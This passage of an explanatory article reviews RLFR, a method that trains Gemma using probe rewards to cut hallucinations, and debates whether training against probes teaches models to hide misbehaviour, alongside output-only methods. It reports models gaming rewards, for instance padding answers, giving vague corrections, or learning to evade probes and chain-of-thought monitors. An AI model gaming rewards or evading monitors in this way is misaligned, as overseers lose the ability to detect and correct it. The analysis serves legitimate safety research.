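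### What happens to a flagged claim

The monitor did somewhat worse on the trained model's inserted-note answers than its AUC of 0.94 might suggest. It caught 56% of the hallucinations (recall), and 85% of its flags fell on real hallucinations (precision). The team did not tune the 0.7 cut-off for this test. A lower cut-off would catch more hallucinations but also flag more true claims, which the trained model would then alter.

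The model fixed 22% of the hallucinations it caught, retracted 36% and failed to resolve 42%. So out of every 100 hallucinations that still appear in these answers, the system fixes about 12, retracts 20, catches but fails to resolve 24, and misses 44.

The balance could be worse on a more accurate model. The monitor wrongly flagged just under 2% of the claims that were not hallucinations, and the system resolved about a third of the hallucinations. At those rates, an answer with 60 claims would need at least three hallucinations for direct repair to do more good than harm. Gemma's answers contained far more than that, but a stronger model's might not. Rewarding the model for defending true claims would be an obvious improvement.

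Some corrections graded as "fixed" are true but vague. The paper includes 20 randomly selected notes, seven of which Gemini graded as fixed. In at least five of those, Gemma denied an invented detail and replaced it with a more general true statement. For example, it had cited a 1984 book on machine learning by Leslie Valiant that doesn't exist. Gemma corrected this by saying that he published his ideas in research papers in the 1980s, without naming the right source, his famous 1984 paper. Twenty notes are too few to estimate how common this is, but they suggest that the rise in fixes partly reflects safer wording rather than better recall of facts.

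Retractions can mislead in other ways. Gemma wrote that European regulators had blocked a merger between Siemens and Alstom in 2005, then wrote that it wasn't aware of a blocked acquisition in that year. Gemini marked this retraction as correct. Regulators blocked the merger in 2019, but a reader could easily conclude from the retraction that it had gone ahead. In another case, which Gemini marked as wrong, Gemma gave the wrong conference and authors for a real paper, then wrote that it didn't recognise the algorithm the paper describes, Soft Actor-Critic, which is widely used.

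In about 3% of answers, the notes disrupted the text. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, Gemma first corrected a detail successfully. Later it said it had never heard of the case, and it spent the rest of the answer discussing the case and then retracting what it had said. Prasad and colleagues expect a more capable model, trained with the notes already in its text, to avoid this.

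### Checks for side effects

The trained Gemma averaged 63.4 claims per answer without inserted notes, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not reduce its hallucinations by making fewer claims.

The team also had Gemini compare the two models' answers on accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity, without being told which model wrote which. It chose the trained model's answer in 508 of 999 pairs (50.9%), which is indistinguishable from chance. Training evidently didn't make the answers worse overall. But Gemini had web search and was told to consider accuracy, so a 10% drop in hallucinations was apparently too small to affect its choices.

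Both checks used answers without inserted notes, so they provide little evidence about the system behind the 58%, where notes interrupt each answer about half a dozen times. The team doesn't report whether people or Gemini prefer those answers to the originals.

The trained model also took ten standard benchmarks. For four of them, the paper also quotes Google's own scores for the original Gemma.

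| Benchmark | What it tests | Google's score | Before RLFR | After RLFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of many academic subjects | 71.9 | 69.2 | 67.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | – | 26.3 | 27.3 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 83.8 | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 94.4 | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 85.7 | 55.4 | 55.2 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | – | 83.8 | 83.6 |
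| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | – | 78.1 | 78.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | Hard school science | – | 72.5 | 72.9 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | – | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a word refers to | – | 76.6 | 76.6 |

Most scores changed little. The largest change was the two-point fall on MMLU, the test closest to factual knowledge. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so if the team used them all, the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Prasad and colleagues nevertheless describe performance as preserved, and Goodfire claims "no degradation on standard benchmarks".

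The mathematics results are also less reassuring than they look. The team measured 23.3% on MATH for a model that Google scored at 83.8%, and attributes such gaps to differences in prompting, answer extraction and scoring. A test that misses most of a model's correct answers may not detect damage to its abilities.

### Probes against a language-model judge

Gemma could also grade its own notes in words, without probes. To compare the two methods, the team had the original Gemma write 256 notes for each flagged claim, then selected one using either the reward probes or scores from 1 to 10 that Gemma gave when asked. In both cases, they chose the action by majority vote.

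A single note resolved 17% of the hallucinations the monitor caught. Choosing from 256 notes raised this to 22% with Gemma's own scores and 34% with the probes. (The gap is nearly 15 points in the paper's text but about 13 in its table.) In an earlier version of the project, the team trained a policy on Gemma's scores, and it hallucinated more than before. They found this experiment too expensive to repeat with the final method.

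Prasad and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations rank the notes well even though Gemma can't produce that ranking when prompted. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's grades, while Gemma as a judge was given only a prompt. Using a copy of Gemma fine-tuned on the same grades as the judge would make the comparison fairer.

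Goodfire suggests three possible reasons why the model doesn't use the information it has. The model may fail to distinguish prompts that call for facts from prompts that call for invention, such as requests for fiction. Its earlier training may have rewarded confident invention because facts are hard to check. Or the parts of the network that assess a claim may have little influence on the parts that write it. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

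### The cost of the rewards

The team estimates that having Gemini grade the notes for the first 300 training steps would have cost

32,768 notes × 300 steps × $0.035 per search = $344,064

Computing the probe rewards over the same steps took 12.43 hours on 128 GPUs. At $2.40 per GPU-hour, that cost $3,818, about one-ninetieth as much.

Goodfire's post puts the cost of all 360 steps at "roughly $2.5k", which is less than the paper's total of $3,818 even though it covers more steps. The post also says that the same budget would buy three to five steps with Gemini as the judge. At the paper's price of $1,147 per Gemini step, $2,500 would buy only two steps, and $3,818 would buy slightly more than three. The figures may come from different runs or GPU prices, but neither source explains the difference. The paper's estimate is more useful because it shows the calculation, though it covers only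 the rewards, not writing the notes or updating the weights.

The ninetyfold saving also leaves out the cost of the labels needed to build the probes. Gemini checked nearly five million claims twice, in batches of up to ten, which took about a million requests. It then graded almost 700,000 corrections and retractions. At one search per request and the same price, all this would cost around $60,000. With that included, a first training run with probes would cost about a fifth as much as one with Gemini. Later runs could reuse the probes and come closer to the ninetyfold saving.

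The Gemini estimate isn't a firm minimum either. It leaves out Gemini's charges for text and the extra notes that the training method discards, which would raise the cost. However, it also counts a separate search for each of the 32 notes about the same claim. Searching once per claim and sharing the results would reduce the bill to about $10,800, although corrections that introduce new facts would need separate searches. As another compromise, Prasad and colleagues suggest using an expensive checker only when the probe is unsure.

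### Gemini as teacher and examiner

Gemini labelled the claims that trained the probes, counted the hallucinations in the final test, graded the notes and judged the preference test. As with the labels in Obeso's work, Gemini may have marked some true but obscure claims as false. The probes would then learn to flag such claims, the model would learn to withdraw them, and the evaluation would count each withdrawal as a success. The team checked more than 500 random examples by hand, with its own web searches, but doesn't report how often it agreed with Gemini.

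Claims that Gemini can't confirm or refute don't count as hallucinations, and the training data had about eight of them per answer. If the trained model replaced some false claims with ones that nobody can check, its hallucination count would fall. The main results don't show whether this happened.

Even so, Gemini's verdicts are a much better measure than the probes' own scores, which can rise without any real improvement. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports such a failure in a robot-control model. Some of the model's SAE features were associated with success in a small pilot, but selecting actions that scored much higher on those features didn't make the robot succeed more often. RLFR's probes were trained on far more examples of success and failure, and their scores weren't used to measure its gains.

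The test covers a narrow range of uses. All 999 held-out prompts come from LongFact++, split almost equally among biography, medicine, law and citations. The training questions also covered science, history and geography, but the test set has no separate categories for them. Every prompt asks for a long, maximally detailed answer, and every result comes from one 12-billion-parameter model. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the method would perform on short questions, in long conversations or on answers that must stick to a supplied document.

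## Whether training on a probe spoils the probe

RLFR rewards Gemma for notes that score well on a probe. Many people who work on AI safety think developers shouldn't train models this way, because they want to keep probes for finding out what a model is doing when its answers look fine. If a hallucination probe stops working, people can still check facts such as dates, but a detector inside the model could be the only warning of deception.

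### The objection in four steps

1. Training rewards whatever satisfies the detector. An honest answer and a dishonest one that the detector misses earn the same reward.
2. Training can therefore raise the reward either by changing the behaviour or by removing the sign of it that the detector reads.
3. Removing the sign may be easier. Cheating can depend on circuits all over the network, while a simple probe reads a single direction.
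4. Once the sign has gone, a low score is no longer reassuring, and the developer has lost an independent check.

Suppose a probe flags 18 of every 100 claims before training and two afterwards. The developer can't tell from these scores alone whether the model has almost stopped inventing things or still invents as much as before in a form the probe doesn't detect.

The blogger Zvi, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), turned this into a rule: train on a model's final output, never on the method behind it or on the technique for inspecting that method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had made a more careful claim in 2022, quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly thoughts that are harder to detect. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the text in which a model reasons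 before it answers.) How much of each a method produces is an empirical question, and researchers have found that models can learn to evade probes under some training conditions.

### The last place to look

In the LessWrong comments on Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), one critic argued that developers need a held-out detector, one not used in training. A developer who trains on answers can still check the chain of thought, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still check the activations. But if a developer trains on the activations and the bad behaviour seems to vanish, the critic wrote, "the obvious possibility is that now you've just got obfuscated internals".

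The same critic expects companies to use any profitable technique until somebody proves that it hides misbehaviour. The critic says this has already happened with chains of thought, which Anthropic originally trained on, and that OpenAI had to write a paper to argue against the practice. The critic thinks the burden of proof should fall on the companies instead.

Nanda replies that all alignment training optimises some stand-in for good behaviour. He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid it on activations, and thinks experiments should settle the matter. He also doubts there is much to lose yet, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. But a probe that is too unreliable to use in an audit is also a poor source of rewards.

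A commenter on williawa's *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) suggested a way to work out when training on a detector would pay off. Suppose each model a company trains is misaligned and caught with probability c, misaligned and missed with probability m, and otherwise aligned. If the company discards every model it catches and starts again, the one it finally keeps is misaligned with probability

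m / (1 − c)

With c at 40% and m at 10%, 10/60 of the models that pass the audit are misaligned, or about 17%. If the company instead trained on the detector, and this aligned every model the audit would have caught, only 10% would be misaligned. If training only made those models undetectable, 50% would be. Training on the detector therefore gives a lower rate of misalignment than auditing only if it hides fewer than one in six of the misaligned models the audit would have caught and aligns the rest.

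The pseudonymous williawa objected that a real model isn't simply aligned or misaligned, since it misbehaves only some of the time. Starting again with a large model is also very expensive. But the formula makes the right comparison, because critics are weighing training on a detector against using the same detector as an audit, rather than against having no detector.

### What the gradient can reach

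The crudest way to use a probe in training is to add its score to the loss and backpropagate through the probe. The gradient then specifies exactly how to change each activation to lower the score. williawa expects this to fail, because gradient descent can slightly rotate one representation far more easily than it can rebuild the circuits behind a behaviour.

Reinforcement learning gives no such instructions, because the score only makes whole answers more or less likely. If a model writes 32 answers and an accurate probe flags 16 of them as cheating, nearly all of the other 16 are honest, so training mostly reinforces honesty. williawa cites an experiment on cheating in which this worked well and the probe lost a little accuracy.

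By the same reasoning, training can reduce cheating yet leave the probe unable to detect the cheating that remains. Suppose a model cheats on half of its answers, and the probe flags 90% of the cheating answers and no honest ones. Training then eliminates the flagged answers and leaves the rest in their original proportions.

| | Honest | Cheating, missed by the probe | Cheating, caught by the probe |
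|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| After training | 91% | 9% | 0% |

Cheating has fallen by more than four-fifths, but the probe detects none of what remains. A real model could do better than this if it learned to be honest in general, or worse if it learned new ways to get past the probe.

One of Nanda's critics guessed that reinforcement learning does more harm than sending the gradient through the probe. The critic thought that sending the gradient through the probe would probably break only that probe, while reinforcement learning might teach the model to avoid triggering other probes too. Nanda doesn't yet know how much harder a probe is to break when the gradient doesn't pass through it.

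He worries more about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so. Retraining lets the probe follow the sign when it moves, which probably makes the method more effective, but it also pushes the model towards activations that no probe can read. If the probe stays fixed, a developer can probably still train a new one afterwards that works.

### What the frozen copy blocks

RLFR's reward probes stay fixed and read a frozen copy of Gemma, so the trained model can raise its reward only by changing the text it writes. But the probes may still score a note as a good correction when it isn't one, and using a frozen copy would not make the missed cheats in the table any easier to detect.

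Prasad and colleagues tried to limit this with their rules on legibility, substance and vagueness, but such rules help only against tricks somebody has thought of. They also argue that a very simple probe leaves less room for spurious solutions than a large reward model does.

The team looked at which words the reward probes weighted most heavily. In examples of successful corrections, these were mostly names and the words that relate them, while in a failed correction more of the weight fell on punctuation. This pattern is mildly reassuring, but the team calls the method coarse, and a few examples can't show how the probes treat unusual text.

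Gemini's grades are better evidence. As training went on, Gemini marked more of the notes as successful, which wouldn't have happened if Gemma had learned only to write text that scores well on the probes. But the probes were also trained on Gemini's labels, so this check isn't fully independent.

### Did the probes survive?

Goodfire reports that, surprisingly, the probe can still detect hallucinations in the trained model. But in the paper, different probes supplied the rewards. Training never rewarded Gemma for lowering the detection probe's score, so the fact that this probe still works is little evidence against the objection that training on a probe spoils it.

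How well the probe survives training is hard to measure. On the trained model's activations, the monitor caught 61% of hallucinations when the software kept the notes separate, and 88% of its flags were right. The earlier AUC of 0.94 came from the original model's activations, with Gemini marking where each claim began and ended. In live use, the localisation probe does the marking. Because both the model and the marking method changed, and an AUC isn't directly comparable with results at a single cut-off, these figures don't show how much accuracy the probe lost through training, if any.

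The team tested the reward probes separately. The trained Gemma wrote 32 notes for each flagged claim, and the probes helped choose one, first using the original model's activations and then the trained model's. By Gemini's count, the chosen notes fixed and retracted essentially the same share of hallucinations either way, so a developer doesn't have to keep the original model in memory to run the finished system.

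This test checks the order of the scores, not their size, so it doesn't show whether the probes stayed calibrated. A monitor with a fixed cut-off could still start accepting notes it should reject.

The test may also be too weak to reveal much damage. In the main results, where notes were inserted into the answers, choosing the best of 32 candidates added little to the total reduction in hallucinations, so poor choices may not do much harm either. The choice could matter more in the transfer test, which kept the notes separate.

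The evidence also comes from a single random seed, after 360 training steps. Prasad and colleagues say that more optimisation could plausibly make evading the probe easier than learning the intended behaviour. A developer would have a reason to train for longer, because the share of hallucinations that Gemma fixed was still rising when the run ended.

Hallucination may be an unusually easy case for training on a probe. Nanda points out that gradient descent takes the easiest route to reward, so a probe only has to be harder to fool than the wanted behaviour is to learn. Gemma could nearly always earn some reward by admitting doubt, which it learned to do within 60 steps. A model that could succeed at its task only by deceiving someone would have no such easy alternative to fooling the probe. Training can also damage an interpretability tool even when no probe supplies the reward. In Bhalla's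 experiments, steering during DPO weakened the refusal direction.

### Keeping rewards away from beliefs

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts the objection for ordinary language models but not for every possible design. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he calls the straightforward version of this training almost certainly a very bad idea, unless interpretability becomes good enough to detect every bad thought. He thinks the human brain uses a safer version.

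Byrnes gives compassion as an example. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see it. So the brain's reward system must respond to something inside the brain's model of the world, much as a probe does. He argues that this doesn't corrupt the world model, because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways.

In his simplified account, a plan's appeal is a weighted sum of the beliefs about it:

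appeal = w · b

Here b lists a person's beliefs about a plan, and w lists their desires. If they believe the plan will save money and hurt a friend, b = (1, 1). If w = (1, −3), the plan's appeal is 1 − 3 = −2. Rewards change w, while b changes only when predictions turn out wrong, so rewards can make the person care less about the friend but can't directly make them believe the friend is unhurt.

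On 13 February, Byrnes added a correction about a system that already has two deceptive plans, only one of which sets off the alarm. Rewards won't directly create the undetected plan, but they will favour it if it arises by chance, and they may also develop it gradually from partial versions. The missed cheats in the table reflect the same weakness. Byrnes still considers the design worth studying, though he is open to the possibility that it won't work at all.

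In RLFR, as in Byrnes's design, the reward can't alter the network that the probe reads. But the model being trained doesn't store its beliefs separately, so the same update can change both what it represents and what it tends to write. williawa ranks probing a frozen copy above ordinary reinforcement learning on a probe, and Byrnes's design above both, but expects that design to be hard to build with language models. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested using gradient routing to confine the probe's influence to the parameters responsible for desires, but acknowledged that such parameters may not exist.

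### One set of tools to train, another to test

Goodfire proposes using different tools for training and testing, so that testing remains an independent check. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as SAEs, because they run at every step. A developer has to test a model thoroughly only once, before release, so testing can use slower tools. For testing, Goodfire suggests LatentQA, which answers plain-English questions about activations, and AI agents that spend a long time investigating a model.

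Whether this works depends on which cases the second tool misses. In the example above, 9% of answers still cheated after training, and the first probe missed all of them. Suppose the second tool also catches 90% of cheating answers in general. If its errors are independent of the first probe's, it will catch 90% of the remaining cheating answers, and fewer than 1% of all answers will be undetected cheating. If it misses the same cases as the first probe, it will catch none of them, and the model will appear not to cheat at all.

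Nobody has yet shown that two such sets of tools fail independently. Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent things, which limits how different they can be. Goodfire is more hopeful about flexible tools such as LatentQA, but calls all the possible solutions hypothetical for now. Nanda says he doesn't know whether training against a probe would break tools of that kind too.

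Another way to keep a check in reserve, proposed in *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?*, is to leave training on interpretability until last and run all safety evaluations on the version saved just before it. Those evaluations would be sound for that version but couldn't detect a fault introduced by the final stage.

A commenter on williawa's post suggests never using a probe score as a reward. Instead, the developer would monitor training with a probe that detects cheating, stop when its readings rose, find and repair the faulty training tasks, and go back to an earlier checkpoint. Training would then give the model no incentive to hide anything, though hidden cheating could still arise by chance. Stopping and rewinding many times would also favour runs that the probe fails to flag, as the audit formula shows.

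### Where developers draw the line

Goodfire's essay says that the possible solutions would need extensive testing before anyone used them to train the most capable models. The host of The Cognitive Revolution introduced his February 2026 interview with Goodfire's McGrath and Dan Balsam by summarizing their position, which was that the techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models today. In a later interview on the show, Balsam argued that developers ultimately have no choice but to control what models learn in training. He also said that developers should avoid some training techniques because they are too likely to cause problems.

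The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the leading AI companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, advises developers, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice". It also warns that reading chains of thought won't catch harms that require no complex reasoning, and that very advanced models may learn to hide their intentions. A developer would most want a working probe in these two cases.

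Developers can break such a rule without meaning to. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, technical errors exposed chains of thought to the oversight signal during the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and one error went unnoticed for a long time. The same exposure had occurred earlier with Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear whether it wanted to avoid it.

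## Reducing hallucinations by training on outputs alone

A developer can avoid spoiling a probe by not training on it. Several teams have reduced hallucinations by checking only what a model writes, and their results are the baseline that methods based on activations have to beat.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep guessing because most tests reward it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of giving the right year for a bridge. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. If a wrong answer costs c points, the guess earns

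0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × c

on average, which is negative once c is more than 3/7, or about 0.43. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, a wrong answer has to cost t/(1 − t) points. That is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

Kalai's team examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, a model that admits uncertainty scores below an otherwise identical model that always guesses, so developers who choose models by these scores will tend to choose the one that guesses. Adding one more hallucination test wouldn't change that, so the team wants the main benchmarks to include a confidence threshold in each question's instructions and to penalise wrong answers accordingly.

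Their theory also explains why models have so much to guess about. Models have to memorise facts that follow no pattern, such as strangers' birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model that has only been pretrained will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a prediction that follows from the argument about incentives. They trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and supplied retrieved documents with each question. The reward was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and *a* for abstaining, and the team varied *a*. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2.

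| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

With ordinary right-or-wrong grading, the model almost stopped abstaining, as Kalai's team would expect. Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 halved the wrong answers and reduced right answers by fewer than four per hundred questions. Raising it again to 0.5 removed another six right answers per hundred and fewer than four wrong ones. (Some of these figures are calculated from the paper's scores.)

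Much of the gain in right answers probably came from learning to use the documents. Without documents, training with a reward of 0 cut Llama's wrong answers on CRAG from 44.5% to 16.3%, while its right answers fell slightly, from 40.1% to 38.7%. Qwen2.5-7B lost more right answers. Across four benchmarks without documents, its right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6% and its wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9%.

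The abstentions were mostly appropriate. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with a reward of 0 abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with right-or-wrong grading answered nearly all of them wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that moderate abstention rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

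A reward like this sets one threshold for everyone, although some users need a stricter one than others. If the model states its confidence instead, each user can choose a threshold. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to state its confidence using proper scoring rules, which give the best average score for an honest probability. Under one such rule, squared error, if an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% gives an average error of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, while stating 90% gives 0.57.

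The team trained the model on mathematics, then tested it on SimpleQA's factual questions. Its confidence was about as well calibrated as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the model got far fewer answers right. Training can therefore improve a model's ability to tell when it is likely to be wrong without teaching it more facts.

### Training on fact-checked long answers

A long answer mixes true and false claims, so a reward for the whole answer has to account for both. One approach turns fact-checks into preference pairs, an idea that goes back to Tian and colleagues' 2023 work on factuality tuning. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, had Llama-3.1-8B write ten answers to each prompt. VeriScore, an automatic checker, split each answer into claims and searched the web for evidence. The two answers with the biggest gap in the share of supported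 claims became the chosen and rejected ones, provided their lengths differed by no more than about 10%. Without that condition, DPO tends to train the model to favor shorter answers.

Supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO raised the share of supported claims from 45.0% to 67.8%, averaged over six sets of prompts. But GPT-4o preferred the new answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. The team then replaced DPO with reinforcement learning, in which the model kept writing new answers and received a reward for each. With this method, 68.1% of claims were supported, and GPT-4o preferred the new answers to the original model's 54.4% of the time. The average answer went from 23.5 supported and 22.1 unsupported claims to 29.0 supported and 10.8 unsupported.

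The better win rate depended on an extra reward for answers that a language model judged better than the original model's. When the team rewarded only the share and number of supported claims, the share of supported claims rose to 74.5%, but the win rate fell to 36.9% because the model padded its answers with true but barely relevant statements. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, the model identified him as an immigration lawyer and then recited facts about immigration law.

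Fact-checking may not account for all of these gains. The trained models reason at length before answering, which the original didn't do, and fine-tuning alone had already raised support to 55.9%. VeriScore also supplied both the reward and the final measurement, although it used different models for each, and no people checked the results.

### One error and no reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarser reward called binary RAR. A checker, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with passages from web pages saved in advance. The reward is 1 if the checker finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any, so an answer with one contradicted claim out of thirty gets the same reward as an answer with twenty.

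"I don't know" also earns a reward of 1, but the penalty for drifting from the original model discourages the model from abstaining every time. Under the exponential tilt from preference training, all answers that earn the same reward become more likely by the same factor. Suppose the original model gets an easy question right 90% of the time, gets it wrong 8% of the time and abstains 2% of the time. If training removes the wrong answers, the model will be right about 98% of the time and abstain about 2% of the time. On a question where it was wrong 95% of the time and abstained 5% of the time, it will always abstain.

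The team compared several kinds of training on Qwen3-8B. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of false claims in long answers and the percentage of wrong answers to short questions. The last column shows a score for general helpfulness, where higher is better.

| Training | Long answers | Short questions | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| DPO on fact-checked pairs | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
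| RL, general quality score | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| RL, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| RL, binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

Rewarding general quality made long answers less accurate, which fits the view that ordinary post-training encourages models to make things up confidently. The training behind the VeriScore row seems to leave out the relevance reward that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found necessary, so the row probably understates what their full method would achieve.

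Binary RAR barely changed the average score on ten general benchmarks, at 62.2 compared with 61.6. The team partly guaranteed this by stopping training if the score on any of them fell by more than 10%. When they weakened the penalty for drift, the model earned reward by writing very short, uninformative answers.

On PopQA, one of the two sets of short questions, the trained model abstained 55% of the time. Out of every 100 questions, its wrong answers fell from 71 to 27, while its right answers fell only from about 20 to 18. When Obeso's team used a probe to interrupt Llama-3.3-70B, a meaningful reduction in hallucinations also eliminated about half the right answers. The models and questions differ, but the contrast suggests that a model can learn to use internal information about which questions it can't answer correctly, without anyone locating that information in its activations.

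### What developers report

Developers already use some tests that penalise guessing. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes three factual benchmarks run without web search. The main score is right answers minus wrong ones, which creates the same incentive as an abstention reward of 0. On 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's set of difficult questions, Mythos Preview got 60.1% right and expressed uncertainty on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right.

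Anthropic claims moderate improvements in factuality for Opus 4.7, according to Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). A 92% honesty rate doesn't imply an 8% hallucination rate, since a model can repeat a falsehood without intent to deceive. *Claude Opus 4.8 Shipped With Honesty Improvements and Mid-Conversation System Messages* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 gives wrong answers at a quarter of its predecessor's rate, and attributes the drop to the model abstaining more often.

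The error rates in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, differ greatly depending on whether claims or responses are counted. Aigazine reports that a grading model with web access found errors in 0.8% of claims but major errors in 5.8% of responses. These rates were 47% and 34% lower, respectively, than those for GPT-5.1.

These figures were reported without any claim that interpretability produced the gains. Opus 4.8 abstains more often, but any of the training methods above could have caused that. Developers have since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

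Independent tests can give much higher hallucination rates. AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, defines the rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. In *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, karozieminski quotes rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, and calls GPT-5.5 the worst flagship model for citations. But a model can have a high rate and still answer more questions correctly than a model with a low one. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 34 wrong and abstains on 6, its rate is 34/40, or 85%. If another gets 20 right, gets 28 wrong and abstains on 52, its rate is only 28/80, or 35%.

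The benchmark's main index would rank these two invented models the other way round. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the index runs from −100 to 100, penalises wrong answers, and is 0 for a model that is right as often as it is wrong. The first model would score above 0 and the second below.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The published reductions look as if they belong in a league table:

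| Method | Model | Prompts | What it counts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLFR with its monitor | Gemma-3-12B | Long, highly detailed answers | Errors left per answer | 58% |
| TruthRL | Llama-3.1-8B | Short questions with documents | Share of questions answered wrongly | 55% |
| RL with VeriScore and relevance | Llama-3.1-8B | Long answers, six datasets | Share of claims unsupported | 42% |
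| Binary RAR | Qwen3-8B | Long answers, two datasets | Share of claims false | 39% |

Binary RAR ranks last here partly because the comparison uses the share of claims that are false, not their number. On biographies, it cut the average answer from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The share of false claims fell by 40%, but their number fell by 76%, from 21.2 to 5.0. Binary RAR would rank first by the kind of count that RLFR uses. That wouldn't make it the better method, because its answers made about half as many claims and so had fewer chances to be wrong, while RLFR's answers kept nearly all their claims.

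The graders also treat doubtful cases differently. Prasad's team leaves out claims that Gemini can neither confirm nor refute, while VeriScore counts a claim without evidence as unsupported. RLFR gets credit for a retraction even though the false claim remains in the text. TruthRL scores an abstention as neutral, though a user who asked an easy question would count it as a failure. The models also differed before training, when about a quarter of Gemma's claims were false, compared with 62% of Qwen3-8B's.

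### The missing comparison

A fair comparison would train copies of one model on the same prompts, using probe rewards for one copy and a different output-based method for each of the others. Every method would get the same budget, including the cost of labels. A grader not used in training would count each copy's correct claims, wrong claims and abstentions, and the researchers would also test each copy on unrelated skills. They should also try the monitor on every copy, since it substantially reduced hallucinations even on the untrained Gemma and might also help a model trained on outputs.

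There seems to be no public comparison between training with a probe and training on outputs alone. Prasad and colleagues estimated the cost of using Gemini with web search as the reward, but didn't train a model that way. Chen, Asai and colleagues compared five kinds of training on the same model, but none used a probe.

Comparing the methods at equal cost matters because RLFR's ninetyfold saving is relative to a live web search for every note, and the output-based methods have found cheaper ways to check facts. Chen, Asai and colleagues stored up to ten web pages per prompt before training and checked each answer in a single pass. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut VeriScore's time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds, although their checker used 32 high-end GPUs, as many as they used to update the model. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searches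 during training by using a checklist of facts prepared in advance and a reward model for truthfulness. Probes may still be cheaper than all of these methods, but probably not ninety times cheaper.
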